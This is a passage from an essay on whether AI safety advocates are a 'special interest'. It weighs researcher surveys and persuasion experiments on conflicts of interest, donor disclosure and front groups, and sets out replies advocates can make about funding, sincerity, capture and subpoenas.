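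Together these figures refute the claim that only people who profit from the fear express it. They don't show that outsiders are "just as concerned" as insiders, because nothing Alexander cites compares the two groups directly. AI Impacts also thinks that researchers at the leading companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less than they used to.

### Who answers a survey

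The low response rate is the obvious weakness. Around 760 people gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, which is 51 per cent of those who answered the question but only about 4 per cent of everyone AI Impacts invited. The true share among all the researchers is presumably between 4 per cent and well over 51 per cent, depending on the views of those who didn't answer.

Self-selection can have a large effect when the subject attracts the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to an event on the subject at Harvard gave a mean risk estimate of 50.5 per cent before it began, compared with 16.2 per cent among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023. The study attributes part of this gap to differences in wording and date, and part to the kind of person who goes to such an event.

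The AI Impacts sample is better than that, since the group invited everyone it could find from the six venues, regardless of their views. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys like this may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Such researchers might dismiss the danger, or might worry more because they expect AI to become powerful soon, so the direction of any remaining bias is uncertain.

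The wording of a question also affects the forecasts. Researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 when the question was about automating every occupation. These forecasts are imprecise, since the answers to two similar questions differ by 56 years, and the researchers' estimates of catastrophe deserve the same caution.

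AI Impacts has itself received grants from Open Philanthropy, which is a reason to check how it chose its sample and worded its questions. Readers can do this themselves. A small poll with no such connection found similar disagreement. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of an AI catastrophe before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg put the risk at 60 to 80 per cent. Others thought the evidence very weak, and some said that nobody knew enough to give a number.

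### Sincere people and who gets heard

Most of Alexander's evidence is about sincerity, and sincere people can still be biased. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues that the technology industry has long promoted a myth of brilliant men building machines no one else can understand, and that its leaders "now seem to believe this myth themselves". On this account their warnings are honest but inflated, because someone who thinks his work is hugely important will also think it hugely dangerous. People who believed early on that AI would be very powerful were also more likely to found AI companies. This would explain, without assuming a plot, why Amodei and Altman were worried before they had companies.

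The explanation works less well for a mathematician in Gothenburg who has never built a chatbot. Its supporters also need to apply it to both sides, because a researcher who has spent years arguing that AI is overrated has a reputation to protect too.

Money can also distort the debate without changing anyone's mind. If a donor funds only researchers who already think AI is dangerous, the public will hear more from them than from equally qualified people who disagree. In *The Flood*, Leicht writes that only a handful of advocacy organisations in Washington work on AI safety, and that most of them have similar ideas about tactics. He expects these organisations to receive much more money from AI company employees who become rich when their employers go public, and he thinks the organisations have "every incentive to guard their turf".

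This affects how much evidence their agreement provides. In the worked example, a warning from one interested expert raised the probability of danger from 20 to 27 per cent. A second expert who had reached the same view independently would raise it to 36 per cent. If the second expert relied on the first one's research, or got her job because she agreed with him, her warning would add little or nothing. Ten organisations that share a main donor and a reading list may therefore provide little more evidence than two or three.

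The linguist Emily Bender, a co-author of the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, makes a related complaint about journalists. In the passage Prospect quotes, she objects to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", in which journalists treat people from the AI industry as authorities whether they are enthusiastic or terrified, and ignore their critics or confine them to a "sceptics box". She doesn't mention anyone's finances. An editor could correct for this by asking more researchers who neither work for an AI company nor depend on a safety donor, though the surveys suggest that some of them would be frightened too.

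## Experiments on what the label does to an audience

Nobody seems to have published an experiment on whether people respond differently to a warning about AI when told that its author belongs to a special interest. But since the 1960s psychologists and political scientists have run similar experiments about scientists, lobby groups and election advertisements. Telling people a specific fact about someone's money usually made them believe that person less, while naming an interest group made little difference.

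### Attacks on motive

In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (2018), Barnes, Johnston and colleagues gave 439 American psychology students a list of short scientific claims, each attributed to a named researcher. One claim was that a chemical in a brand of foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. The claims were invented or obscure, so hardly any of the students would already have had an opinion about them. Half of the twelve claims that counted towards the results came with an extra sentence attacking the research, the researcher or both. The students rated each claim from 1 (strongly favour) to 6 (strongly oppose), and the team compared these ratings with those of students who had read the same claim without an attack. The team then repeated the experiment with 199 adults from an internet panel.

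The table shows how far each kind of attack moved the average rating towards "oppose". The figure in brackets is Cohen's d, which is that shift divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the answers varied. Researchers usually call a d of 0.5 a medium effect.

| What people read | Shift among students | Shift among adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a serious flaw, such as no control group | 0.63 (0.44) | 0.57 (0.39) |
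| The scientist fabricated data for this study | 0.70 (0.51) | 0.67 (0.50) |
| The scientist fabricated data for an earlier study | 0.79 (0.58) | 0.93 (0.65) |
| The scientist had a financial conflict of interest | 0.59 (0.41) | 0.83 (0.58) |
| The scientist's degree came from a university with low standards | 0.07 (0.05) | 0.07 (0.06) |
| Other researchers think the scientist is sloppy | 0.15 (0.11) | 0.12 (0.08) |

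The conflict of interest did about as much damage as outright fraud. In the foot powder example, people read only that the scientist had been a paid consultant to the manufacturer for more than eight years, which is not an accusation of wrongdoing. The attacks on competence had no significant effect in either group. If the same is true of AI, a critic who says that a safety researcher is in someone's pay will hurt her more than one who calls her hysterical. (The attacks on competence were fairly mild, though, and a harsher one might have worked.)

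The effect on a real argument about AI is probably smaller. The people in these experiments knew nothing else about foot powder and cancer, while most people have been hearing about AI for years. The experiments also presented the conflict as fact, but when David Sacks accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, his readers can ask what he has to gain. Nobody replied on the scientist's behalf, and the team measured opinions immediately, so the experiments can't show how long the doubt lasted.

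Lukas Gierth and Rainer Bromme studied something closer to a real dispute in *Attacking science on social media* (2020). They showed people Facebook posts with scientific claims about subjects like vaccination and genetically modified crops, followed by hostile comments. People's existing attitudes largely determined how they judged the claims and the comments. Comments about the researchers' motives lowered people's opinion of the researchers' integrity, but not of their expertise. So on a familiar subject, an attack on motive may damage someone's reputation without changing many minds about the claim.

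Knowing who funded a study can also affect how experts judge it. For a 2012 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues asked 269 American doctors to judge summaries of invented drug trials. The doctors had less confidence in a trial when the summary named a drug company as the funder, even for the most rigorous trials. So even a congressional aide who knows the technical literature might trust a good report less because of its funder.

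### Scientists who take sides

A researcher with nothing to gain financially can still look partisan once she asks for a law. John Kotcher of George Mason University and his colleagues tested whether such advocacy makes scientists less credible. In the summer of 2014, they showed Americans a biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and a single Facebook post by him. In some versions of the post Wilson only gave information, and in others he discussed possible policies, urged people to act or recommended a particular measure. A member of the team describes the experiment in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*.

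According to Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*, the experiment used a nationally representative sample of 1,235 people. Wilson lost credibility only when he called for new nuclear power plants. The team concluded that climate scientists have "considerable latitude" to engage in some kinds of advocacy.

It is hard to say which of Wilson's posts a call for AI regulation most resembles. Asking companies to test their models is probably closer to the posts that did him no harm. A call to ban superintelligence might be closer to his post on nuclear power. Wilson also had no visible funder, and no one was attacking him.

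Some of the same researchers looked directly at motives in a follow-up, *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017). More than 2,400 Americans read about a scientist who took a position on flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. Taking a position sometimes raised the scientist's credibility, and in one case lowered it. Much depended on whether people thought the scientist wanted to serve the public or to persuade it, and the special-interest charge is meant to influence that judgment.

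Support for a political party seems to be riskier than support for a policy. After the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden in 2020, Floyd Zhang surveyed more than 4,000 Americans and told some of them about the endorsement. Trump supporters who learned of it trusted the journal much less. This suggests that the Bull Moose Project's figures on donations to Democrats could hurt safety groups' standing with Republicans.

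### Speaking against one's own interest

If an apparent interest makes a speaker less persuasive, speaking against that interest should help. Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested this in 1966 by having students read an interview in which either a prosecutor or a career criminal argued that the courts should have more power or less. The criminal persuaded nobody when he argued for weaker courts, but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human*, a psychology textbook, uses the experiment to illustrate that people trust speakers who seem to have nothing to gain.

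Adam Berinsky found something similar in *Rumors and Health Care Reform* (2017), which examined the false rumour that President Obama's health reform would set up "death panels" to decide which patients deserved care. The most effective correction in the study came from a Republican politician, whose party stood to benefit from the rumour.

Like the criminal, the head of an AI company who says that AI might kill everyone seems to be arguing against his own interest by criticizing his product, so people should find him unusually believable. But if critics convince people that he wants regulation because it will shut out his rivals, his warning will seem self-serving and he will lose this advantage. That may be why critics so often accuse companies of regulatory capture instead of simply saying that the companies are wrong. For the same reason, the charge could do more harm to Dario Amodei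 than to an academic whom nobody had expected to defend AI.

### The group and its argument

In *How interest groups influence public opinion*, Dür (2018) separated the effect of an argument from the effect of knowing who made it. In early 2015 he surveyed 6,826 people in Britain, France and Germany about a proposed trade agreement between the European Union and the United States. A control group only gave its opinion. The others first read an argument for or against the agreement that was either vague (it would benefit the economy) or specific (it would create 150,000 jobs). Some saw no named source, while others saw the argument attributed to business associations in general, the country's main business association, Greenpeace or Friends of the Earth.

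The specific arguments changed opinions. Dür's model, using France as the example, estimated support for the agreement at 40 per cent in the control group, 46 per cent among people who read the claim about jobs, and 19 per cent among those who read the specific argument against it, which concerned legal protection for foreign investors. People who knew little about the agreement changed their opinions the most.

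The sources made no significant difference overall, even when the argument was vague. People did notice them, since those who saw the main business association's name were more likely to say later that it supported the agreement. Dür also asked people beforehand how much they trusted each group, in case the effects on those who trusted it and those who didn't cancelled out. He found only a small effect, among people who distrusted the main business association.

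In June 2016 he ran another experiment, with about 4,000 people in Germany and Spain, on the Paris climate agreement. This time people read only that a group was for or against the agreement. The source mattered in one case. Support fell well below the control group's when people read that Friends of the Earth opposed the agreement, but not when they read that large companies opposed it. People don't expect an environmental group to oppose a climate agreement, so its opposition gave them new information.

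Newer work mostly agrees with Dür. Heike Klüver and her co-authors tested messages supporting two climate policies in two countries, and found that messages from interest groups worked no better than the same kind of message with no group named. *Are citizens responsive to interest groups* describes a field experiment in which a consumer organisation sent campaign material to more than 5,000 people. The material changed what they intended to do as consumers but not their attitudes. A likely explanation, from Jungherr, Wuttke and colleagues (2021) in *A Source Like Any Other*, is that few people know interest groups well enough to have strong feelings about them. In their survey experiment, people's trust in the source changed the effect of messages from political parties but not from interest groups.

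Two differences between the studies help reconcile these results with the foot powder experiment. Dür named a group and left people to work out what it might gain, while Barnes and colleagues told people exactly who was paying the scientist. Dür also gave people arguments to consider besides the source. The claim about foot powder rested entirely on one scientist's research, so anyone who stopped trusting him had no reason left to believe it.

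Warnings about AI come in both kinds. The label should hurt the credibility of a researcher's estimate of the chance of catastrophe more than that of her account of the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI has confirmed. If Dür is right, calling METR or Encode a special interest will also mean little to voters who have never heard of them, unless the critic adds a damaging detail.

An attack from the White House is different because it shows people which party is on which side. Burnitt, Gars and Stalinski (2025), in *Politics of Food*, studied 5,566 people's support for food regulation. Everyone saw the same scientific arguments, but support was 26 per cent lower when the administration behind the regulation belonged to the party they opposed. When President Trump calls fears about AI "a HOAX", many Republicans may therefore become less worried because he said so, without forming any view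 of who funds the safety groups. Some Democrats may become more worried for the same reason.

### Disclosing the money

Reformers hope that voters will discount a political message once they know who paid for it. Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky tested this in *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain* (2013). They showed 1,213 people an attack advertisement from the 2010 Senate race in Missouri, which the super PAC American Crossroads had made against the Democrat Robin Carnahan. Some then saw a list of the group's five largest donors and how much each had given, while others read a news article about the group.

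People who saw the list were more supportive of Carnahan than those who saw only the advertisement. A news article naming the donors had no clear effect, according to Raw Story's *Disclosing donors hurts political attack ads, but keeping them secret hurts worse* (2013). But an article saying the group kept its donors secret made the advertisement even less effective than the list did. This would be a problem for Public First Action and the Bull Moose Project if many voters knew that both hide their donors, but most voters who see a group's advertisements never read an article about its funding.

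*Examining the Effect of Disclaimer Options on the Effectiveness of Group Advertising* cites a similar result from Ridout, Franz and Fowler (2015), who invented a campaign advertisement and varied its sponsor. An attack by an unknown group worked better than the same attack by a candidate, but disclosing the group's donors removed the advantage. Groups with many small donors did no better after disclosure than groups with a few large ones. People may therefore distrust a group for having any donors, which makes it doubtful that a safety group could escape suspicion by replacing a large donor such as Jaan Tallinn with ten thousand small ones.

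The form of disclosure also matters. Lesenyie tested different states' disclosure rules and found that an advertisement that disclosed only an unfamiliar group's name usually did as well as one with no disclosure. A voter who reads "Paid for by Jobs and Democracy," for example, does not learn that the money came through a group supported by Anthropic.

Disclosure can also make the speaker behave worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had students guess the value of coins in six jars. The guessers saw each jar briefly from a distance, while advisers who could examine it closely sent them a suggested figure. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate and others when it was high. Some of the guessers whose advisers gained from high guesses were told about that incentive.

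| | Average suggestion | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser paid for accuracy | about $16.50 | about $14 |
| Adviser paid for high guesses, undisclosed | about $20 | about $17 |
| Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed | about $24 | about $18 |

Disclosure led the advisers to raise their suggestions by about $4. The guessers became more sceptical, but not enough to offset this, so their guesses rose by about a dollar. The guessers also became less accurate and earned less money. Cain and his colleagues suggested that some advisers exaggerated because they expected guessers to discount the advice, and that others felt free to exaggerate once they had given fair warning.

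An AI safety group that discloses its donors, or a venture capitalist who mentions his portfolio before testifying, might exaggerate for the same reasons. But the advisers in the experiment were anonymous students who would never meet the guessers again, whereas an evaluator whose forecasts are repeatedly wrong will lose its reputation, and other experts can check at least some of its work.

Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found a different problem in *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013). People who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest trusted the advice less but were more likely to follow it, because refusing would have implied that the adviser was corrupt. This pressure to comply weakened when they could decide in private. It probably has little influence on someone reading an article about METR, but it might affect a legislator meeting face to face with an evaluator he likes.

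### Exposed front groups

People object much more strongly to a group that has lied about who it is. When Lock and Seele asked participants to read short descriptions of lobbying campaigns, participants rated an organisation that pretended to be a grassroots movement as barely trustworthy or authentic, especially if they thought such deception was common.

The loss of trust also extends to groups that did nothing wrong. In *Poisoning the Well*, Edward Walker and Andrew Le report two survey experiments in which people learned that a local advocacy group was secretly a front for a corporation (in one experiment) or a think tank (in the other). In both, trust in advocacy groups in general fell significantly.

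Leading the Future's undisclosed payments to influencers may therefore have damaged trust in its opponents as well as in itself. A safety group caught making such payments could do the same damage. Walker and Le told people that the group in their experiment really was a front, so they did not test a false accusation. People who believed a false accusation would presumably react the same way, so making one could help anyone who wanted the public to distrust every group in the debate.

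Front groups can influence people as long as nobody finds out who is behind them. In one experiment, students who visited the websites of fake grassroots organisations became less certain about the causes of global warming. Dür's results suggest that this effect comes mainly from the arguments on the sites, regardless of who appears to be making them.

### What polls show about AI

Polls about trust in the organisations involved in AI usually ask whether people trust them to develop or manage the technology. In April 2025, the Pew Research Center reported that 59 per cent of American adults and 55 per cent of the AI experts it surveyed had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. When a company warns about AI, this distrust could lead some people to suspect the warning and others to take it as confirmation that the company's product is dangerous.

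Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe compared a wider range of organisations in a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans for the Centre for the Governance of AI. Half of the respondents had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers to develop AI in the public's interest, and slightly fewer had that much confidence in technology companies. Zhang and Dafoe also asked about nonprofits and gave OpenAI as an example. OpenAI has changed so much since then that the answers are weak evidence of public confidence in the groups that now warn about AI.

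Academics may have lost that advantage. A 2025 paper by researchers associated with the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center found that Americans viewed AI scientists less favourably than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they believed AI scientists' work was having unintended consequences. People who believe this might welcome a warning from an AI scientist, or might wonder why she helped build the technology.

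None of these polls measured whether people think the warnings are sincere, and no poll from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done so. Asking about this would cost little. A pollster could say that the heads of some AI companies have warned that AI might cause human extinction, then ask whether they say this mainly because they believe it, mainly because it helps their companies, or for both reasons. Half the sample could answer the same question about nonprofits.

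### An experiment on the label itself

To find out what the label does, researchers would need to vary it while keeping everything else the same. They could give people an identical warning about AI and attribute it to a nonprofit, a university professor or the head of an AI company. For each speaker, one group would read only the warning. A second would also read that critics call the speaker a special interest, a third would read the warning and a true, specific fact about the speaker's funding, and a fourth would read the warning with both the label and the fact. In addition to these twelve groups, a thirteenth would read no warning, so that the researchers could tell whether the label weakens the warning, cancels it or leaves people less worried than they were before.

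Afterwards everyone would estimate the risk, say how much they trusted the speaker and other safety groups, and give an opinion on a particular bill. The researchers should ask the same questions again a month later. They should also repeat the experiment with an investor as the speaker, warning that regulation will destroy start-ups, to see whether the label hurts both sides equally.

An 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d between two groups, at the usual level of significance, requires about 16 ÷ d² people in each group. In the foot powder experiment, the conflict of interest had an effect of about 0.4 among students. If the label has half that effect on a familiar subject, each group needs about 400 people and the whole experiment about 5,200. An effect of 0.1 would require nearly 21,000. A polling company could survey the smaller sample within a few weeks.

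### Why the polls cannot show that the attacks failed

Most voters in the November 2026 exit poll still had a negative view of AI after two months of attacks on the safety advocates. The poll doesn't establish whether the attacks worked, because nobody knows what voters would have thought without them.

Polls alone cannot show whether the attacks reduced support for regulation. Suppose that support rose from 60 to 66 per cent during those months. Without the attacks it might have reached 70, in which case they lowered it by four points, or only 63, in which case they raised it by three. The timing also makes their effect harder to isolate, because Jacob Coxon's resignation both set off the attacks and alarmed the public. Critics will usually attack hardest when the warnings are gaining support, so attacks and rising support will tend to appear together even if the attacks are effective.

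A national average can also hide changes that cancel out. If Republicans became less favourable to regulation after Trump's posts and Democrats became more favourable, the average might not move, but a bill that needs 60 votes in the Senate would be harder to pass. Some of the attacks may also not have been meant for voters. Public polls don't measure whether a senator decides not to hire a Horizon fellow or a donor gives to a less controversial cause.

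People who believe the accusation that AI companies are frightening the public for profit distrust those companies, and may well want the government to control them as a result. Support for regulation would then rise while trust in Anthropic fell.

The same problem applies to claims that the attacks succeeded. Tyler Johnston pointed out that the White House repeated the attacks, but it had its own reasons to oppose regulation. Its posts show that politicians found the charge useful, but not whether it persuaded anyone else.

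## What advocates can do in reply

Nobody seems to have tested replies to the special-interest charge in the AI dispute, so advocates must partly guess which to use. A reply can work only if it addresses the specific accusation. For example, a list of donors does not answer an accusation that a researcher is lying, and a researcher who gives up her shares has not explained who funds her employer.

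### Charges about money

Advocates can answer questions about money most simply by publishing the figures. A useful list gives each donor's name, the amount, the date and any conditions, since a reader who sees twenty names without amounts can't tell whether one donor pays for nearly everything. It should also mention donors' shares in AI companies. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face attack with METR, has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, so anyone who doubts Redwood's findings can start by examining that grant.

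Critics can use a published donor list against an advocacy group. In one experiment, a list of donors made a group's attack advertisement less effective, but a news article saying the group hid its donors weakened it more. A group that expects reporters to look into its funding is therefore probably better off publishing its donors first.

An organisation can also refuse money from AI companies and their employees, as METR does. Doing so will soon mean giving up more money. Anthropic plans to set aside 5 per cent of its shares for a public benefit fund, which would be worth about $75 billion at its flotation valuation of $1.5 trillion. KSL reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until next spring. A group that refuses this money may come to rely more on its existing donors. If the largest of them is Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation owns Anthropic shares,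 relying more on him would strengthen a different link to the company.

Someone with a conflicting stake can sell it or give it up, as Dan Hendrycks did with his shares in Gray Swan. Moskovitz instead gave his Anthropic shares to his foundation. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times article from the day of the flotation, in which Moskovitz says that he and his wife invested "to promote safety". That may well be true, but the foundation still stands to gain from the company's success. Selling the shares would answer the charge better, though the foundation would give up any further rise in their value and perhaps some influence over the company.

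A reply about money can be accurate but too narrow. Protos reports that after Kevin Bass attacked METR's funding, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that the donated Anthropic shares had not literally gone to Coefficient Giving. A commenter objected that this missed the point, and brought up the marriage between Coefficient Giving's co-founder and Anthropic's president. Berger could have added that Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from the couple who donated the shares.

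Where selling is impractical, the person with the stake can stay out of decisions it might affect. A grantmaker who is married to an Anthropic executive, for example, can leave grants to Anthropic's evaluators to colleagues. This is easy to do, but outsiders usually can't check it, and someone who supplies most of a foundation's money can't realistically withdraw from all its grant decisions. That person can instead pay grantees several years in advance, so that they can publish something the funder dislikes without worrying about next month's salaries.

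Advocates can reduce their dependence on a single funder by widening their donor base. A group that gets $4 million of its $5 million budget from one foundation would have to raise $2 million elsewhere to halve the foundation's share without cutting its budget. That would take 40,000 gifts of $50, and finding that many donors requires staff and advertising. Alarming appeals may also raise more money than careful ones, which could give the group a new reason to exaggerate.

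PauseAI US has tried to widen its base of supporters, though not yet of donors, by welcoming anyone who agrees with its proposals, whatever their reason for worrying about AI. Transformer describes some of the risks. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved into AI safety, fears that an alliance with broader anti-AI groups would be overwhelmed by passionate people who understand the problem poorly. He cites the argument over data centres' water use as an example. A mass movement also attracts people its leaders can't control. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat by a Stop AI activist, and both Stop AI and PauseAI had to issue statements condemning violence.

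Audiences may not reward a group for recruiting many small donors, since groups that had them did no better in the experiment on disclosure than groups with a few large donors. The group would still be more independent, because with 40,000 donors it could offend any one of them without losing much of its funding.

### Donor names and donor privacy

In April 2026 Transformer argued that safety groups funding election campaigns should name their donors. It criticized Public First Action for passing millions of dollars from unnamed donors to its super PACs, which defeated the purpose of the disclosure rules. It saw less need for disclosure when a nonprofit only holds educational events or conducts polls.

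Public First Action campaigns for openness from AI companies. Transformer accepted that openness about donors has a different purpose, which is to guard against corruption rather than dangerous technology. But in both cases outsiders need information to check what a powerful organisation is doing.

Public First Action declined to comment on its donors, as is its general policy. Six other people had given directly to the super PACs, so their names were on the public record. One was Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic and was willing to be named even though his employer invites awkward questions.

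The legal argument for donor privacy in the United States comes from the civil rights movement. In the 1950s Alabama tried to expel the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, partly for failing to register as an out-of-state corporation. A state court ordered the NAACP to hand over its records, and fined it $100,000 for contempt when it withheld the names of its ordinary members.

The Supreme Court unanimously threw out the fine. In *National Association for the Advancement of Colored People v. State of Alabama*, Justice Harlan (1958), writing for the court, accepted evidence that members had lost jobs and faced threats of violence after their names became known. He thought disclosing the list would make some members leave and discourage others from joining. Alabama replied that private citizens were responsible for any reprisals, but Harlan answered that those citizens could act only after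 the state had made the names public.

The court has been less protective of people who fund election campaigns. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) it upheld a federal law requiring candidates and political committees to report everyone who gave more than $100 in a year. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Invalidates California Donor Disclosure Rule on First Amendment Grounds* (2021) explains that the justices thought voters benefit from knowing where campaign money comes from. The challengers had also shown no harassment on the scale the NAACP had suffered. A minor party that could show such harassment might still win an exemption.

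In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), two conservative charities challenged a California rule that required charities to send the state attorney general a confidential list of their larger donors, generally those who had given at least $5,000 in a year. The Supreme Court ruled for the charities, six to three. Chief Justice John Roberts agreed that the state had an important interest in preventing fraud, but wrote that California was demanding the lists from every charity in advance and had hardly any use for them. The trial court had not found "a single, concrete instance" in which collecting a list beforehand had helped an investigation.

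The U.S. Supreme Court's *Americans for Prosperity Found. v. Bonta* also recounts that the two charities had suffered threats and harassment, and that California had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of the confidential lists on its website. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, objecting that the majority no longer required challengers to prove that disclosure would probably expose them to threats or reprisals.

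Donors named in campaign finance reports can also become targets. In his article *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta*, named after the court case, Bradley Smith describes how a group called Accountable America used such reports in 2008 to write to nearly 10,000 conservative donors. The group threatened to publicise their names if they kept giving, hoping to stop the contributions.

These rulings limit what a government may demand, but they don't settle what a group should publish voluntarily. Most large donors to AI campaigns have a weaker claim to secrecy than the NAACP's members had. Michael Cohen gave $500,000 to Public First's network under his own name, and nobody seems to have reported any reprisal against him. An OpenAI engineer who gives $200 to a nonprofit that his employer has subpoenaed has more to fear, and his gift buys hardly any influence.

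A sensible compromise would be to name large donors and keep small ones anonymous. The NAACP told Alabama who its officers were, how many members it had in the state and what dues they paid. An AI safety group could likewise publish how much of its income comes from unnamed donors, and how much of that comes from people with shares in AI companies.

Transformer has the better argument about super PACs, because their main donors are rich and are paying to influence voters. A group that has promised anonymity to past donors should keep its word, but it can stop promising anonymity to new ones.

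### Charges of insincerity

Advocates accused of not believing their own warnings can point to what they have given up or risked because of them. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to disparage the company. According to Astral Codex Ten, this could have cost him $2 million in shares. OpenAI gave up the power to take back such shares after the terms became public, so he seems to have risked the money without losing it. It is hard to see why he would have taken that risk if he didn't believe his own warnings.

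Most advocates have no such story. The director of a nonprofit may have turned down a much higher salary, but a critic can say that she prefers influence to money, and her finances can't disprove that. A movement that overemphasizes its resignations also encourages people to distrust every researcher who stayed in a job.

Advocates can also point to statements they made before they had anything to gain. Astral Codex Ten quotes a New Yorker account of Page Hedley, whom Dario Amodei hired in 2017 as OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. Hedley gave executives a presentation on how AI developers might avoid a "catastrophic" arms race by forming a coalition, which could eventually work with an international body like NATO. He recalled that Greg Brockman kept asking how OpenAI would raise more money and win. Amodei's circle was therefore discussing cooperation between AI companies about nine years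 before Anthropic's flotation. Hedley's slides are better evidence of this than his memory of Brockman's reaction, because Hedley and Amodei were on the same side of a bitter dispute.

A new organisation has no old documents to cite, but it can start a record by publishing dated forecasts and saying in advance which findings would make it less worried. It then has to report failed forecasts and reassuring results as prominently as alarming ones. These reports will sometimes be embarrassing, and opponents will quote them, but an organisation that cared only about raising the alarm would be unlikely to publish them.

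Evidence of sincerity can at most stop an argument about advocates' character, which leaves the audience time to consider the argument about AI.

### Charges of capture

Advocates accused of helping big AI companies can support exemptions for small ones. The sponsors of SB 1047 and SB 53 did this, which gave them a rebuttal that anyone could check by reading the bills. Critics such as Andreessen Horowitz and David Sacks still said that state regulation would hurt start-ups.

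Exemptions can also leave gaps. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but nothing to sell could train a dangerous model and still have too little revenue to fall under SB 53's heaviest duties. A threshold based on computing power would catch that laboratory, but as training methods improve, developers will be able to build equally capable models below the threshold. The government could also help small developers by paying for their safety tests, so that the fixed cost of testing doesn't favour their largest competitors.

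It also helps advocates to be ready to say when they last disagreed with their supporters, a question Walter Mondale avoided in his presidential campaign. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that "we shouldn't trust industry, nor should we allow it to set the narrative." A campaign group risks very little by making a general statement like this. Specific disagreements are more convincing, especially if the company stands to lose something. Encode fought OpenAI over SB 53, for example, and METR wrote that Anthropic had understated how fast its AI research was accelerating.

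Evaluators take the greatest risk when they criticise a company, because they may lose access to its models. They could lower the risk by getting the company to agree in advance not to withdraw access over an unwelcome finding. But no group should invent a disagreement to look independent. Encode and Anthropic both supported SB 53, and Encode can say so and explain why it thought the law was good.

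### Replies to any charge

An advocate can reply with evidence that does not depend on who presents it. If a critic says that METR's donors make its account of the Hugging Face attack worthless, the advocate can point to OpenAI's own technical report. This works well for test results and past events that others can examine, but badly for an estimate of the chance of human extinction, which rests largely on the forecaster's judgement. An audience may also take silence about money as an admission, so it is usually better to address the funding in a sentence or two before turning to the evidence.

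Many advocates would rather expose the accuser's interests, as Tyler Johnston did with his ten thousand tweets. That is fair when the accuser poses as a neutral expert or applies a standard he could not meet himself. But it does not answer the original question, and often repeats the inference the advocate objects to. If METR's donors do not make its findings false, Sacks's investments do not make his arguments false either. People who accept both accusations may decide that money explains everyone's opinion and stop listening. That would hurt the safety groups more, because they are the ones asking for new laws.

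In the same article, Johnston conceded that many well-funded groups were trying to spread their message about AI risk, and that "any powerful interest group deserves skepticism". An organisation can say the same about itself. If it admits that it is an interest group in the political scientists' neutral sense, says which laws it wants, and asks people to judge it on its evidence, critics have little left to uncover.

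If advocates declare an interest, opponents can quote the admission and leave out the rest. Declaring an interest also helps only groups with evidence that other people can check. The coin-jar experiment suggests that people who have declared an interest may feel freer to exaggerate.

### Subpoenas and lawsuits

According to Field, Johnston learned from his lawyers that legal professionals thought the requests in OpenAI's subpoena "unreasonable" and that he did not have to produce every document. A federal court can cancel or narrow a subpoena that imposes an undue burden, and can penalise a lawyer who took no reasonable steps to avoid that burden. Advocates can also invoke the First Amendment against a private company's demand, because a court would have to enforce the demand. In 2010 the federal appeals court that covers California used this reasoning to protect the internal messages of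 people who had campaigned for the state's ban on same-sex marriage.

Nonprofits recently gained another defence against state officials. New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed the names of donors to First Choice, a religious charity that runs anti-abortion pregnancy centres. On 29 April 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously held that First Choice could challenge the subpoena in federal court before a state court enforced it. The Iowa Legislative Services Agency's *United States Supreme Court Decision* explains that the threat of enforcement was already an injury because it discouraged people from giving. The court did not decide whether the subpoena was lawful. Its ruling would not have helped Encode against OpenAI, because OpenAI is a private company.

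Congress is harder to resist, and Bass has called for a congressional investigation of METR's finances. In July 2026 the House Ways and Means Committee subpoenaed a left-wing activist group for information about its donors (Sundaram, 2026, *The People's Forum, NYC-based activist group, hit with House subpoena*). In 1975 the Supreme Court refused to block a Senate subpoena for an antiwar group's bank records, although the group said the records would reveal its donors. The recipient of a congressional subpoena can usually get a court to hear its objections only by refusing to comply and risking punishment for contempt.

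A nonprofit could sue an accuser for defamation, but it would usually be a bad idea. Calling a group a "special interest" is an opinion, and American courts do not punish opinions. Bass's claim that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll" is a statement of fact, but if a court treated METR as a public figure, METR would have to prove that Bass knew the claim was false or seriously doubted it. Bass's lawyers could also demand METR's financial records during the suit.

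Advocates may also be sued for defamation. Many states let defendants seek early dismissal of a suit over speech on a public issue, and often let them recover legal fees. The best protection is to make accusations no stronger than the documents support.

### An answer at a hearing

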